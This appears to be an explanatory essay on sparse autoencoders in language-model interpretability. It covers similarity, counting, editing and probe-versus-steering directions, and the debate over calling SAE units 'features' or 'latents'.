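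| f | The SAE's code (Bricken and colleagues); the function from the input to a layer's activations (Kim and colleagues) |
| φ | The map into feature space (kernel methods); a feature, as a structure in activation space (Barez and colleagues) |

The most stubborn cause is that an SAE is itself a neural network. Its code is the output of its hidden layer, and so it is quite literally an activation vector, only of a different network. "Latent neurons" is an accurate name from that point of view. The likeness goes further, because an MLP block in a transformer has the form that Barez and colleagues give as

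Δh = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where σ is a nonlinear function. If σ is ReLU, this matches the SAE's encoder and decoder symbol for symbol. What differs is the training: the SAE learns to return its input, whereas the MLP learns whatever update to the stream helps the model predict text. Barez and colleagues even cite recent findings that the wide middle layer of an MLP offers fairly interpretable units without any SAE.

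The length of a vector doesn't always settle which space it belongs to. BERT's residual stream has 768 numbers per token, and the middle layer of its MLP has 3,072, which would also be an ordinary width for a small SAE. A surer test is whether removing the network that computes the vector changes the language model. Removing the MLP changes the model, but an SAE can be removed without affecting how the model runs.

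## Conclusions that fail when one space is taken for another

Using these names loosely does little harm until a researcher measures something in one space and draws a conclusion about another. The coloured-shapes layer is small enough to show how such conclusions go wrong. Its first number is +1 for red or −1 for blue, and its second is +1 for triangle or −1 for square.

### Similarity

Researchers usually measure how similar two vectors are by their cosine, the inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The activations for a red triangle, (1, 1), and a blue square, (−1, −1), have cosine −1, but their axis codes, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), have cosine 0 because they share no active latent. The activations for a red triangle and a red square, (1,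 −1), have cosine 0, but their axis codes share the red latent and have cosine 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5.

| Two pictures that share | Activations | Axis codes | Diagonal codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One property (red triangle, red square) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither property (red triangle, blue square) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU makes every entry of a code zero or positive, so the inner product of two codes can't be negative. A cosine of 0 between codes means only that no latent is active in both, and the activations they encode may be at right angles or exactly opposite. The axis codes still rank activations at right angles as more similar than opposite ones, but the diagonal codes don't. Someone who grouped pictures by their diagonal codes would find four unrelated kinds and no sign of colour or shape.

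A cosine of 0 isn't a neutral baseline in activation space either, because cosines depend on where the origin is. Suppose the layer added 10 to both of its numbers and the next layer subtracted 10 again. The network would compute the same thing as before, but the red triangle, now (11, 11), and the red square, now (11, 9), would have cosine 0.995. Something similar happens in real models. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) compared activations from randomly chosen prompts at an early layer of GPT-2 small. Even after subtracting the SAE's decoder bias, the average cosine between two activations was about 0.42. A cosine of 0.4 between two texts at that layer therefore doesn't show that they have anything in particular in common.

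### Counting

An SAE can rebuild the four coloured shapes exactly with two, four or eight latents. Two are enough if the decoder bias is (−1, −1). One latent then adds (2, 0) for red pictures, the other adds (0, 2) for triangles, and the output is a blue square when both are off. The axis and diagonal SAEs have four latents each. To get eight, we can replace every latent of the diagonal SAE with two copies that each take half its value. The reconstruction and the L1 penalty stay the same, so the duplicates do not increase the loss.

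In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. Programmers often choose powers of two like these for practical reasons, and the totals don't measure how many features Claude has. Excluding dead latents, those that stayed at zero over a sample of ten million tokens, doesn't turn the total into a count of features either. About 2, 35 and 65 per cent of the latents were dead, which leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live ones. The live total still grows with the size of the SAE, and it also depends on how the SAE is trained, since better training should reduce the share of dead latents, according to the paper.

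The larger SAEs divide some concepts more finely and also add rarer ones. The smallest SAE has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. A group of latents for earthquakes appears in the two larger SAEs but has no counterpart in the same region of the smallest. The paper also compared whether chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own latents with how often they occurred in the training text. A concept was more likely than not to have its own latent once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion live latents.

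The number of latents isn't a reliable upper or lower bound on the number of features. Splitting one feature into eleven latents makes the count too high, missing rare features makes it too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Editing

A researcher can change a code by hand, decode it and put the result back into the network. Take the diagonal SAE and switch on the latents for "red triangle" and "red square" together, each at its usual value of 1.41. The decoder returns

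1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) + 1.41 × (0.71, −0.71) = (2, 0)

No picture produces this activation, (2, 0), although each latent has a value that it often takes on real pictures. In the next layer, the red-triangle neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) outputs 1, as it would for a real red triangle. The red-square neuron ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 1) also outputs 1. Encoding the activation with the SAE doesn't reveal the problem, because it returns the same code that the researcher wrote.

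Removing a latent can have the same effect. If we switch off "red" in the axis code of a red triangle, the decoder returns (0, 1), a triangle with no colour. The axis SAE also lets us switch on red and blue together, and they cancel.

Mishra and colleagues' theorem on steering suggests that exact mismatches of this kind are normal in language models, so how the network reacts to them matters more. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations from SAE latents and tested them in two ways. In the first, they started from a real activation, moved it towards a target in steps of 0.5, and recorded the step at which the final layer's output changed fastest. This happened at step 41 on average when the target was another real activation, and at step 52 when it was a random vector with matching mean and covariance.

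The simpler artificial targets kept the values in a real code but replaced each active latent with another that fires about equally often. They gave step 50, much closer to the result for random vectors. When the replacements also had roughly the same angles to the strongest latent as in the real code, the average was step 43. These closer imitations still failed the second test. Real activations sit on plateaus, where small random changes hardly affect the output, and the plateaus around both kinds of artificial activation were weaker. The experiment covers one layer of a small model, but it is direct evidence that latents that are individually ordinary can together decode to an unusual activation.

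Edits can also go wrong because an SAE's reconstruction ĥ misses part of the activation, leaving an error e = h − ĥ. Suppose we train the values of the axis SAE with λ = 0.2 and keep its directions fixed. For a coordinate of size 1, the loss for a value a is (1 − a)² + 0.2a, which is lowest at a = 0.9. A red triangle then has the code (0.9, 0, 0.9, 0) and the reconstruction (0.9, 0.9), so e = (0.1, 0.1). If we now switch off "red" and put the decoded vector into the network, the activation becomes (0, 0.9) instead of the intended (0, 1), so the edit weakens the shape as well as removing the colour.

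The remedy is to add the error back. With z for the original code and z′ for the edited one,

h′ = (W_dec z′ + b_dec) + e = h + W_dec (z′ − z)

If the code is unchanged, h′ equals h exactly. If one latent changes, h moves only along that latent's decoder direction. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines all its interventions in this form. Steering adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction, and zero-ablation subtracts the direction multiplied by the latent's current value. Mean-ablation sets the latent to a fixed reference value instead of zero.

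The SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of Claude's activations, so swapping an activation for its reconstruction could lose up to 35 per cent of the variance. With up to 300 latents active on a typical token, removing one of them may well have less effect than the swap. Giglemiani and colleagues cite two earlier results on how harmful the reconstruction error is. Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes a model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the activation. Lee and Heimersheim later found that the errors were not unusual compared with more realistic baselines.

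In the example above, adding the error e back gives (0.1, 1) instead of (0, 0.9). This keeps the shape intact but leaves a tenth of the red, which the latent never controlled because it was in the error. An ablation with little effect could therefore mean either that the feature doesn't matter or that enough of it survived in e. Adding e back also doesn't help with (2, 0), where the problem is the combination of latents.

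### Reading and writing directions

The direction that best detects a feature is often different from the direction along which the network stores it. Suppose a layer stores two features with values f₁ and f₂ along the directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so that h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂. If we read the first feature by taking the inner product of h with w₁, we get

h · w₁ = f₁ + 0.6 f₂

and the reading is 0.6 when only the second feature is present. The vector v₁ = (1, −0.75) does better. Its inner product with w₁ is 1 and its inner product with w₂ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so h · v₁ = f₁ exactly. A linear regression trained to predict f₁ from these activations would find v₁.

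Although v₁ is the better detector of the first feature, w₁ is the better vector for editing it. Adding w₁ to the activation raises f₁ by 1 and leaves f₂ unchanged. Since v₁ = 1.56 w₁ − 0.94 w₂, adding v₁ raises f₁ by 1.56 but also lowers f₂ by 0.94. If w₁ and w₂ were at right angles, as in the coloured-shapes layer, the same vector could be used to detect and edit the feature, which is perhaps why people so often speak of "the direction" of a feature.

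The same problem arose in brain research before it arose in research on language models. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagine two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). Someone who assumed that large weights show where the signal occurs would wrongly conclude that the second channel contains it. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place. They call (1, −1) a filter and (1, 0), which shows where the signal appears, a pattern.

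Multiplying a linear filter by the covariance matrix of the data converts it into its pattern. In the example with w₁ and w₂, if the features vary independently with variances s₁ and s₂, the covariance matrix is s₁w₁w₁ᵀ + s₂w₂w₂ᵀ. Multiplying this matrix by v₁ gives s₁w₁, the writing direction scaled by s₁, because v₁ is at right angles to w₂.

For every latent, an SAE has an encoder row for reading its value from the activation vector and a decoder column for writing that value into the reconstruction. An SAE for the layer above could have encoder rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) and decoder columns w₁ and w₂, and it would recover any nonnegative feature values exactly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, remark that researchers have been unsure which of the two sets of weights is the "true" feature vector. In their framework, a feature has both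 vectors, and the two can differ. An encoder row has as many entries as the activation vector, so code that adds one to the residual stream by mistake would run without a shape error.

With more features than dimensions, usually no reading direction is perfect. Shi and colleagues split a linear reading of feature i into three parts:

vᵢ · h = (vᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ (vᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + vᵢ · ξ

The sum runs over all the other features, and ξ is the part of the activation that the features don't account for. The first term is the signal, the second is cross-talk and the third is noise. A good reading direction must be nearly perpendicular to the writing directions of the other features. Two writing directions can be close together, because the formula has no term for the angle between them.

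Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case of this. They start with nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, one vector cᵢ for each feature and two spare ones, a and b. In one version, the network writes feature i along cᵢ + 3a and reads it along cᵢ + 3b. Any two writing directions then have a cosine of about 0.9, because they share the large component 3a. This component barely affects the readings, because a is nearly perpendicular to every reading direction. The reading and writing directions of a single feature have a cosine of only about 0.1. The construction is impossible if the reading and writing vectors must all have lengths near 1.

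In the map of latents in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the decoder directions closest to that of the Golden Gate Bridge latent belong to latents for places such as Alcatraz, and the direction for Yosemite is further away. This pattern is useful, but the linear representation hypothesis doesn't require related features to have similar directions, and unrelated features could also have neighbouring directions.

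In trained language models, too, the best direction for detecting a property can differ from the best one for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three models, and the two directions differed in all six cases. A probe can also mislead in a simpler case, when the network holds two copies of a value. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the activation has two coordinates that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing that coordinate does not affect the output.

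### Absence

Conclusions about a feature can depend heavily on the decoder. In Shi and colleagues' example, a layer stores two features in one dimension by outputting h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is independently 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0. We can derive R², the share of a feature's variance that a prediction explains, for each of the two decoders.

A linear probe predicts f₁ as ah + c. Both features have the variance p(1 − p), which we can call s. Because they are independent, h has variance 2s, and its covariance with f₁ is s. The best slope is therefore s/2s = 1/2. The probe leaves unexplained

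f₁ − h/2 = (f₁ + f₂)/2

apart from a constant, and the variance of this is (s + s)/4 = s/2. Exactly half of the variance remains, so R² = 1/2 however rare the features are.

The ReLU decoder predicts f₁ as ReLU(h). It is right when neither feature is present (h = 0), when only the first is (h = 1), and when only the second is, since ReLU turns −1 into 0. It fails only when both are present, because h is then 0 and the decoder misses the first feature. This happens with probability p² and the squared error is 1, so

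R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

which approaches 1 as p shrinks. With p = 0.01 and 10,000 inputs, we expect the first feature on 100 of them and both features on one. The ReLU decoder makes one mistake, while the linear probe still scores 1/2.

The error comes partly from the choice of metric. At p = 0.01, ranking inputs by h places an input with the first feature above one without it 99.5 per cent of the time, so a purely linear reading has an AUROC of 0.995. A researcher who reported AUROC would conclude that the feature is easy to find, while one who reported R² would conclude that half of it is missing.

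In other cases, such as the property "red triangle or blue square" in the coloured-shapes layer, no linear score of the activations helps. The two pictures that have the property lie at opposite corners of a square and the two that lack it lie at the other corners, so no straight line separates the two pairs and a linear regression has an R² of 0. A linear probe on the axis code fails too. The product h₁h₂ identifies the property every time, as does a linear probe on the diagonal code, which only has to add the first and last entries. Being able to decode the property this way doesn't make it a feature of the network, since the decoder may be doing all of the multiplication.

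*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls the situation in the first example non-linear superposition, meaning that some decoder recovers the feature to a chosen accuracy but no linear decoder does. How often this happens depends on how many features are present at once. Garg and colleagues prove that if any k out of m features may be present, a layer needs a width of roughly k² log m for linear probes to read all of them accurately. Decoders that search for the sparsest explanation need a width of only about k log(m/k). Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe, which makes it the same kind of function as an SAE's encoder, hardly improves on the linear case.

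This bound covers the worst case, since the decoder must succeed on every combination of k features. The ReLU decoder for f₁ − f₂ does well on average but would fail such a test. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) requires only that the decoder succeed with high probability on a given combination, and a width of about k log m is then enough for linear reading too. The paper still treats the limits of linear reading as a constraint on standard SAEs, which compute their code in one step, and proposes an SAE that refines its code repeatedly. A standard SAE can therefore have a good decoder direction for a feature and still give the latent the wrong value.

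The lack of a matching latent is even weaker evidence. The diagonal SAE has no latent for "red", but adding the first two entries of its code and dividing by 1.41 recovers redness. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports finding latents for only about 60 per cent of the London boroughs in its largest SAE, although Claude 3 Sonnet can list them all. The search examined only the five most active latents at the end of a short prompt, so it could have missed some. The paper also points out that several broader latents can together identify one thing. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would be enough to identify New York City.

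To show that an activation contains no information about a property, a researcher must find that inputs with and without the property give the same activation. The three arrows at 120 degrees met this condition when all three features were equally strong. But Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in a standard transformer, different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. An unlimited decoder with exact arithmetic could therefore recover any property of the prompt from that activation. A researcher who claims that a language model lacks a feature therefore has to name the kind of decoder that failed and the accuracy it failed to reach, or show that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the property.

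## Whether an autoencoder's units should be called features

People who train SAEs disagree about what to call the units. Anthropic's interpretability team called them features in its two best-known papers on the method, and many researchers still do. In 2024 Google DeepMind's team proposed calling them latents and keeping "feature" for a property of the input or for the network's representation of it. The two teams agree on how an SAE works but differ on whether the name for its units should suggest that the network uses them.

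### Anthropic's usage

Earlier work had found many directions in activation space with a recognisable meaning, and Bricken and colleagues thought it natural to suppose that some basic set of these combines to give the rest. They wrote of this basic set, "We call these directions features." Features in this sense belong to the language model, and an SAE is a tool for finding them. In most of the paper, however, they use the word for whatever the SAE learned. Of the 4,096 "features" in the SAE they studied most closely, 168 are dead and so are not plausible candidates for basic directions of the model.

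*Scaling Monosemanticity* uses "feature" first for the "meaningful concepts" that a network represents as directions, and soon afterwards for the units of the SAE's wide layer. The researchers mean units when they report training an SAE with 34 million features. They also doubt that they have found anywhere near all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and there they mean something in Claude, because they knew exactly how many units they had trained.

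There is a good case for calling an autoencoder's units features. Nobody can list a network's basic directions before training an SAE, and a definition based on properties people already have names for would miss the unfamiliar ones. Bricken and colleagues found an example in base64, a code that turns any computer file into letters, digits and a few symbols. Their SAE with 512 latents had one unit for base64 text, and the one with 4,096 had three. One of the three fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The digit unit is useful because the model's tokeniser usually merges neighbouring digits into a single token, so the token after a digit is probably not another digit. The third unit followed no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it tended to fire on base64 strings that decode to readable text.

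If "feature" means whatever basic parts a network turns out to have, the entries of an autoencoder's learned dictionary were the best candidates available in 2023. Researchers who called them features were stating the hypothesis under test, that these entries were the network's basic parts.

### The evidence that made the name seem earned

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* studied a version of Claude from March 2024. These results are now dated, but they explain why the name "feature" caught on.

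Bricken and colleagues wanted people to be able to describe when each unit fires, and they wanted its effect on the model's output to fit that description. They also wanted the units together to account for much of what the layer does. One of their most detailed examples was a unit for Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the unit fired. Arabic's share of these tokens rose from 25 per cent where the unit was barely active to 98 per cent where its value was above 5. Subtracting the unit's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No neuron matched the unit, and the one that correlated best with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

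The researchers had picked this unit because it was easy to check. To judge more typical ones, co-author Adam Jermyn scored SAE units and neurons without knowing which were which. The team divided each one's range of activity into 11 equal intervals, so that weak activity counted as well as strong. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 units and neurons. By the team's rough standard, a score above 8 meant "quite interpretable". The median was 12 for the SAE units and 0 for the neurons, meaning he could not form a guess about what a typical neuron represented.

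In a related test, Claude wrote a description of each unit from the texts on which the unit fired, and a model used the description to guess which tokens the unit would make more likely to come next. The guesses were right 74 per cent of the time for SAE units and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. These results are more informative than the human scores in one respect, because the descriptions came from the units' inputs while the test was about their outputs. Replacing the MLP's activations with the full SAE's reconstruction preserved 79 per cent of the MLP's improvement to prediction.

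*Scaling Monosemanticity* repeated the comparison with neurons on Claude 3 Sonnet, using 100 randomly chosen SAE units and 100 randomly chosen MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each one from examples of its activity, then used the explanation to predict its activity on new text. The score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activity, and the SAE units scored significantly higher on average. When the team inspected 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. The SAE had not simply rediscovered neurons, since for 82 per cent of the units sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the unit.

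Comparing SAE units with neurons can show only that the units are easier to describe. The superposition hypothesis predicts that neurons will be hard to describe, so a unit can pass this test easily without being one of the network's basic parts. Later researchers have compared units with random baselines instead, which is a harder test.

The paper's most famous result is about one unit of the largest SAE. The unit's strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its weaker ones included references to other San Francisco landmarks. It was the most active unit on the opening of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in each of several languages, and it also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held the unit at ten times its highest recorded value on a prompt where it was normally inactive, Claude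 began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The evidence was more varied for a unit that responded to errors in code. It fired on a variable mistyped as "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero. Setting the unit to three times its maximum activation made Claude report an error in a correct program. Setting it to minus five times that maximum made Claude give the result that a faulty program would have produced without the bug.

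These experiments are good evidence about directions. The researchers had worked out what each unit meant from the inputs that activate it, and the effects of steering fitted that meaning even on inputs that don't activate it. The evidence about the units is weaker. An SAE's code has no negative entries, so a latent can't take a value of minus five times its maximum, and ten times the maximum is far outside its usual range. In practice the researchers were adding or subtracting a long vector in activation space. The change in Claude's output shows that the vector is related to bridges or bugs, but a vector close to many bridge-related features might have worked just as well.

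### What Anthropic left open

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense "composed of features" or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They were agnostic, although finding similar units in a second transformer suggested to them that features have some existence beyond a single model. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries return a coarser summary of it. They also allowed that there may be no good answer to how many features there are, for instance if features form continuous families.

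One of their larger SAEs had over a hundred units that fire mainly on the word "the", each in a different kind of text (physics, for example). This is the same puzzle as the coloured shapes, but in a real model. The model may store "the" and "physics" separately, and the sparsity penalty may lead the SAE to combine them. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the model itself was at least partly responsible for the combinations. If it stored the two separately, its output would be the sum of two effects, one favouring all words that follow "the" and the other favouring all words common in physics. A separate representation of "the" in physics can favour just the nouns that follow "the" in physics, which makes the model's predictions sharper.

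*Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges that there was no ground truth to check a dictionary against, so the training optimised a mixture of accuracy and sparsity as a proxy for interpretability. Measuring how reliably a unit fires when its concept is present was harder than measuring whether the concept is present when the unit fires. The paper says it is quite likely that the features found were orders of magnitude short of all Claude's features, and adds "if that's even the right frame!"

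*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out a tension in these claims. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the units they extract are not the same as human concepts, yet their method of interpretation depends on the two matching. The paper's title illustrates how a name can affect interpretation. Calling a unit "the coffee feature" makes its activity on coffins look like a mistake. If we knew the unit only by its number, we would have to ask what coffee and coffins have in common, which might be only their first few letters.

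### The charge of begging the question

Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team argued against Anthropic's usage in a short post, *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*. The post distinguishes three senses of the word: an attribute of the input, the network's representation of that attribute, and an element produced by a discovery method such as an SAE. All three can appear in one sentence, as when someone reports that feature 3242 of an SAE recovers the linear feature a network uses to represent a feature of the text.

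The post describes calling an autoencoder's units "features" as sloppy at best. At worst, the name "SAE feature" assumes that the units are interpretable or useful, which is what the researcher is supposed to show. For example, the statement that SAEs find a model's features could be false if it is an empirical claim. But if features are defined as whatever an SAE learns, the statement is true by definition, and a reader may mistake it for a discovery.

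In the coloured-shapes layer, someone who counted the diagonal SAE's four units as the network's features would wrongly conclude that the network has no red feature, even if red were the only property that the next layer used.

The team therefore prefers to use "feature" for the attribute and for the network's representation of it, and to call the SAE's unit a latent. This separates the question of whether a network has a localised representation of numbers, and if so where it is and how many dimensions it takes up, from the question of whether any latent in a particular SAE describes it well. A network could have a number feature that no latent in a given SAE matches.

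Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) had already adopted the convention in *Gemma Scope*, DeepMind's collection of SAEs. They use "latents" to distinguish what an SAE learns from the conceptual features that may make up the model's own representations. In a footnote, they acknowledge that earlier papers, some by the same team, used "feature" for both. Their introduction still uses the older term. They count "more than 30 million learned features" in over 400 SAEs, then concede that many of them probably overlap. That concession would hardly be necessary for a count of latents, since nobody would expect hundreds of separately trained SAEs to learn entirely different units.

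"Latent" isn't a perfect word either. Lieberum and colleagues introduce it for a learned direction, which is a vector in activation space, but they also describe latents as active, and activity is a number in the code. The term distinguishes the SAE from the network, but it doesn't distinguish the SAE's directions from the numbers in its code. Dictionary learning has long used the word "atom", but a commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the units aren't atomic, because larger SAEs split them.

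### When the two words would be interchangeable

"Latent" and "feature" are interchangeable only if the linear representation hypothesis is true in its strong version, which covers practically everything a layer represents. The weak version has better support but isn't enough, because a latent can add only one fixed direction to the reconstruction. If the layer represents a feature in another way, the SAE will still learn latents from the activations, but no single latent will be equivalent to that feature.

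The strong version does not require the directions to mean anything to people. Suppose the coloured-shapes layer had a third output that only sets how much a later layer scales its own numbers. This output would have its own direction, as the strong version requires, but someone who looked through the pictures might find no property to name it after. "Monosemantic" refers to the expectation that each direction has one human meaning. This is therefore a separate assumption, and it could be true of many directions even if the strong version were false.

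The SAE must also have exactly one latent for each feature, and that latent must fire whenever the feature is present and at no other time. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes how this one-to-one match can fail: a feature for punctuation marks may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. If the model's behaviour depends on the general category, the dictionary has three latents for a single model feature, and none of them is equivalent to it.

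A unit can also stay silent when the property it tracks is present. In a sample of texts that Bricken and colleagues examined, the Arabic unit did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic unit fired in exactly those places. Using DeepMind's terms, we can say that the feature was present throughout the text but one of its latents was inactive on those examples, whereas using Anthropic's, we have to say that the Arabic feature was off on Arabic text.

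It isn't obvious when two latents count as the same feature. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) define a latent as a pair, the function that gives its value on each input and its decoder direction. They prove that two latents from different SAEs can have the same decoder direction but never fire on the same input, even when both SAEs reconstruct their data exactly.

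Two latents can also have the same value on every input but different directions. If a book contains only red triangles, some bolder than others, every activation is (t, t) for some positive t. The red latent of one axis SAE and the triangle latent of another then both equal t, although their directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles.

Suvorikova and colleagues also compare latents by their effects, meaning the change in the model's output when someone removes a latent's contribution. If the rest of the network is linear, the similarity of two latents' effects is a measure of how much they fire together multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the rest of the network has transformed them. In the book of red triangles, a later layer that adds the two coordinates would respond identically to both latents. The latents would then have the same activity and the same effect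 but unrelated directions. People who define a feature as a latent therefore have to choose which comparison determines whether two latents are the same feature.

Ordinary sentences about SAEs also change their meaning with the definition:

| Sentence | If a feature is a unit of the SAE | If a feature belongs to the network |
|---|---|---|
| "We extracted 34 million features" | The researchers trained an SAE of that width | They identified 34 million things that the network represents |
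| "This feature is dead" | The unit stays at zero on a large sample | The network never represents the property, so it is unclear what the feature is |
| "The Arabic feature is off here" | The unit's value is 0 | The network doesn't represent this text as Arabic |
| "Features split as the SAE grows" | One unit of a small SAE corresponds to several units of a larger one | Training an SAE changes the network it describes, which is impossible |

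### Usage in 2026

By 2026 DeepMind's convention was widely used outside DeepMind, though not universally. Like Suvorikova and colleagues, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows it, and a footnote defines a feature as a ground-truth concept the model operates on and a latent as a learned SAE direction that may encode one. Its experiments change the meaning of texts in controlled ways and record which latents become active or inactive. These changes in the latents did not match the changes in meaning as people understand them. The distinction matters here because calling the latents features could easily have led a reader to conclude that the model itself is poor at tracking how much the meaning has changed.

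*Gemma Scope 2*, a later release of the same kind, also uses "latent" for the units of transcoders, which are networks that learn to approximate an MLP's output from its input through a sparse code. The pun in the title *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) works best for readers who distinguish "latents" from "features". Exercises for newcomers to interpretability were using "SAE latents" by October 2024.

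The older usage remains common. Anthropic's 2025 papers on circuit tracing still call the units of their transcoders features. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a philosophy paper, calls a unit in the SAE's middle layer a "feature neuron". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the nonzero entries of a code as "active, interpretable features", which makes interpretability sound like part of the architecture rather than something to test.

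Researchers who use "feature" for both the network's features and the autoencoder's units often distinguish the two with an adjective, which works well enough unless the adjective is left out. Bricken and colleagues call the network's features "true features". *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) aims to separate "genuine high-level features" from units that merely respond to particular tokens. Barez and colleagues, who define features as belonging to the network, use "candidate feature" for a structure that a method has identified, and warn that it may be only one of many representations of the same concept.

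### Four uses, and the case for a single word

Shruti Joshi, Aaron Mueller and colleagues list four uses of "feature" in *Position*, a February 2026 paper on causal claims in interpretability. Early researchers often meant a single neuron. Others mean a direction in activation space along which activations vary with some property, as in work on concept activation vectors and steering. Joshi and colleagues say "the dominant current usage" refers to elements of an SAE's dictionary. Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour, may also use the word for a circuit's components.

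All four are things inside a model, or inside an SAE attached to it, that a researcher can change to see what happens. They don't include the attribute of the input, which comes first in DeepMind's list. Joshi and colleagues think the ambiguity reflects real disagreement about the right level at which to study a network. On that view, the shared word "feature" is useful because it lets people argue about which internal units deserve attention without first agreeing on an answer.

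Their own definition deliberately counts any subspace of a representation as a feature, where the representation can be the activations themselves or the output of a learned map such as an SAE's encoder. Showing that a feature means anything takes further evidence. Under this definition, a latent is automatically a feature because its axis is a line in the space of codes, and calling it one doesn't presuppose that it is meaningful. However, a random direction is a feature too, so it would be trivial to say that an SAE has found features. *Position* makes the related point that although researchers usually want to claim that an SAE's features correspond to a unique set of concepts, the training result alone supports only the claim that the SAE has found a sparse basis with low reconstruction error.

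The same paper shows why "latent" can confuse researchers in causal representation learning. They try to recover the hidden factors that generated some data, and they call those true factors latent. DeepMind's convention instead uses "latent" for the estimate and "feature" for what it may be an estimate of.

Custom is another reason to keep the single word "feature". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the established name "feature circuits" for circuits made of latents, on the grounds that people commonly interpret latents as features that the model uses. It still calls the individual units "latents". Many researchers will probably settle on the same compromise, since "feature splitting" and "dead features" are also fixed phrases that would be inconvenient to replace.

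The best argument for keeping "latent" and "feature" as separate words is that doing so does little harm if Anthropic's conjecture is right. If a future SAE has exactly one latent for every feature of a network, people could stop distinguishing them and lose nothing. If no SAE can do this, researchers with only one word would have trouble describing the failure, because "the SAE's features are not the model's features" sounds like a contradiction. The argument doesn't depend on a low opinion of SAEs, since the team that made it had just trained and released more than 400 of them.

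## The view that features are what the network computes with

An SAE's latents may differ from the units that the network uses. In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that a difference is likely because an SAE receives only the activations of one layer. They said that such a method finds features of the activations, which need not be features of the model. Their argument also applies to principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions in which data vary most, and to the inspection of single neurons.

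The group gave a working definition of each kind of feature. Features of the activations are the parts that give the shortest description, in bits, of a layer's activations. Features of the model are the parts that make the causal graph of the whole model as simple as possible. Each feature is a node in this graph, and an edge joins two nodes if the earlier one helps compute the later one. The best decomposition has few edges and divides into separate modules that do different jobs.

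Suppose the layer after the one representing the coloured shapes has one neuron that fires for red and another that fires for triangles. If the features are colours and shapes, the graph needs two edges. If they are the four combinations, it needs four, because "red triangle" feeds both neurons while "red square" and "blue triangle" feed one each. If the later layer instead had a single neuron that fired for red triangles, the combinations would give the simpler graph. The earlier layer's activations are the same in both networks, and so is their shortest description.

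### Structure that the network ignores

The group's first example is a network that computes some function of two numbers, x and y. In all the data, the pair lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve, even though it is a property only of the data. Real data contain a great many such relationships, and a network of limited size can't learn to use them all. Many of the unused ones still appear in its activations, because the activations are functions of the inputs. Understanding the activations completely could therefore be harder than understanding the network.

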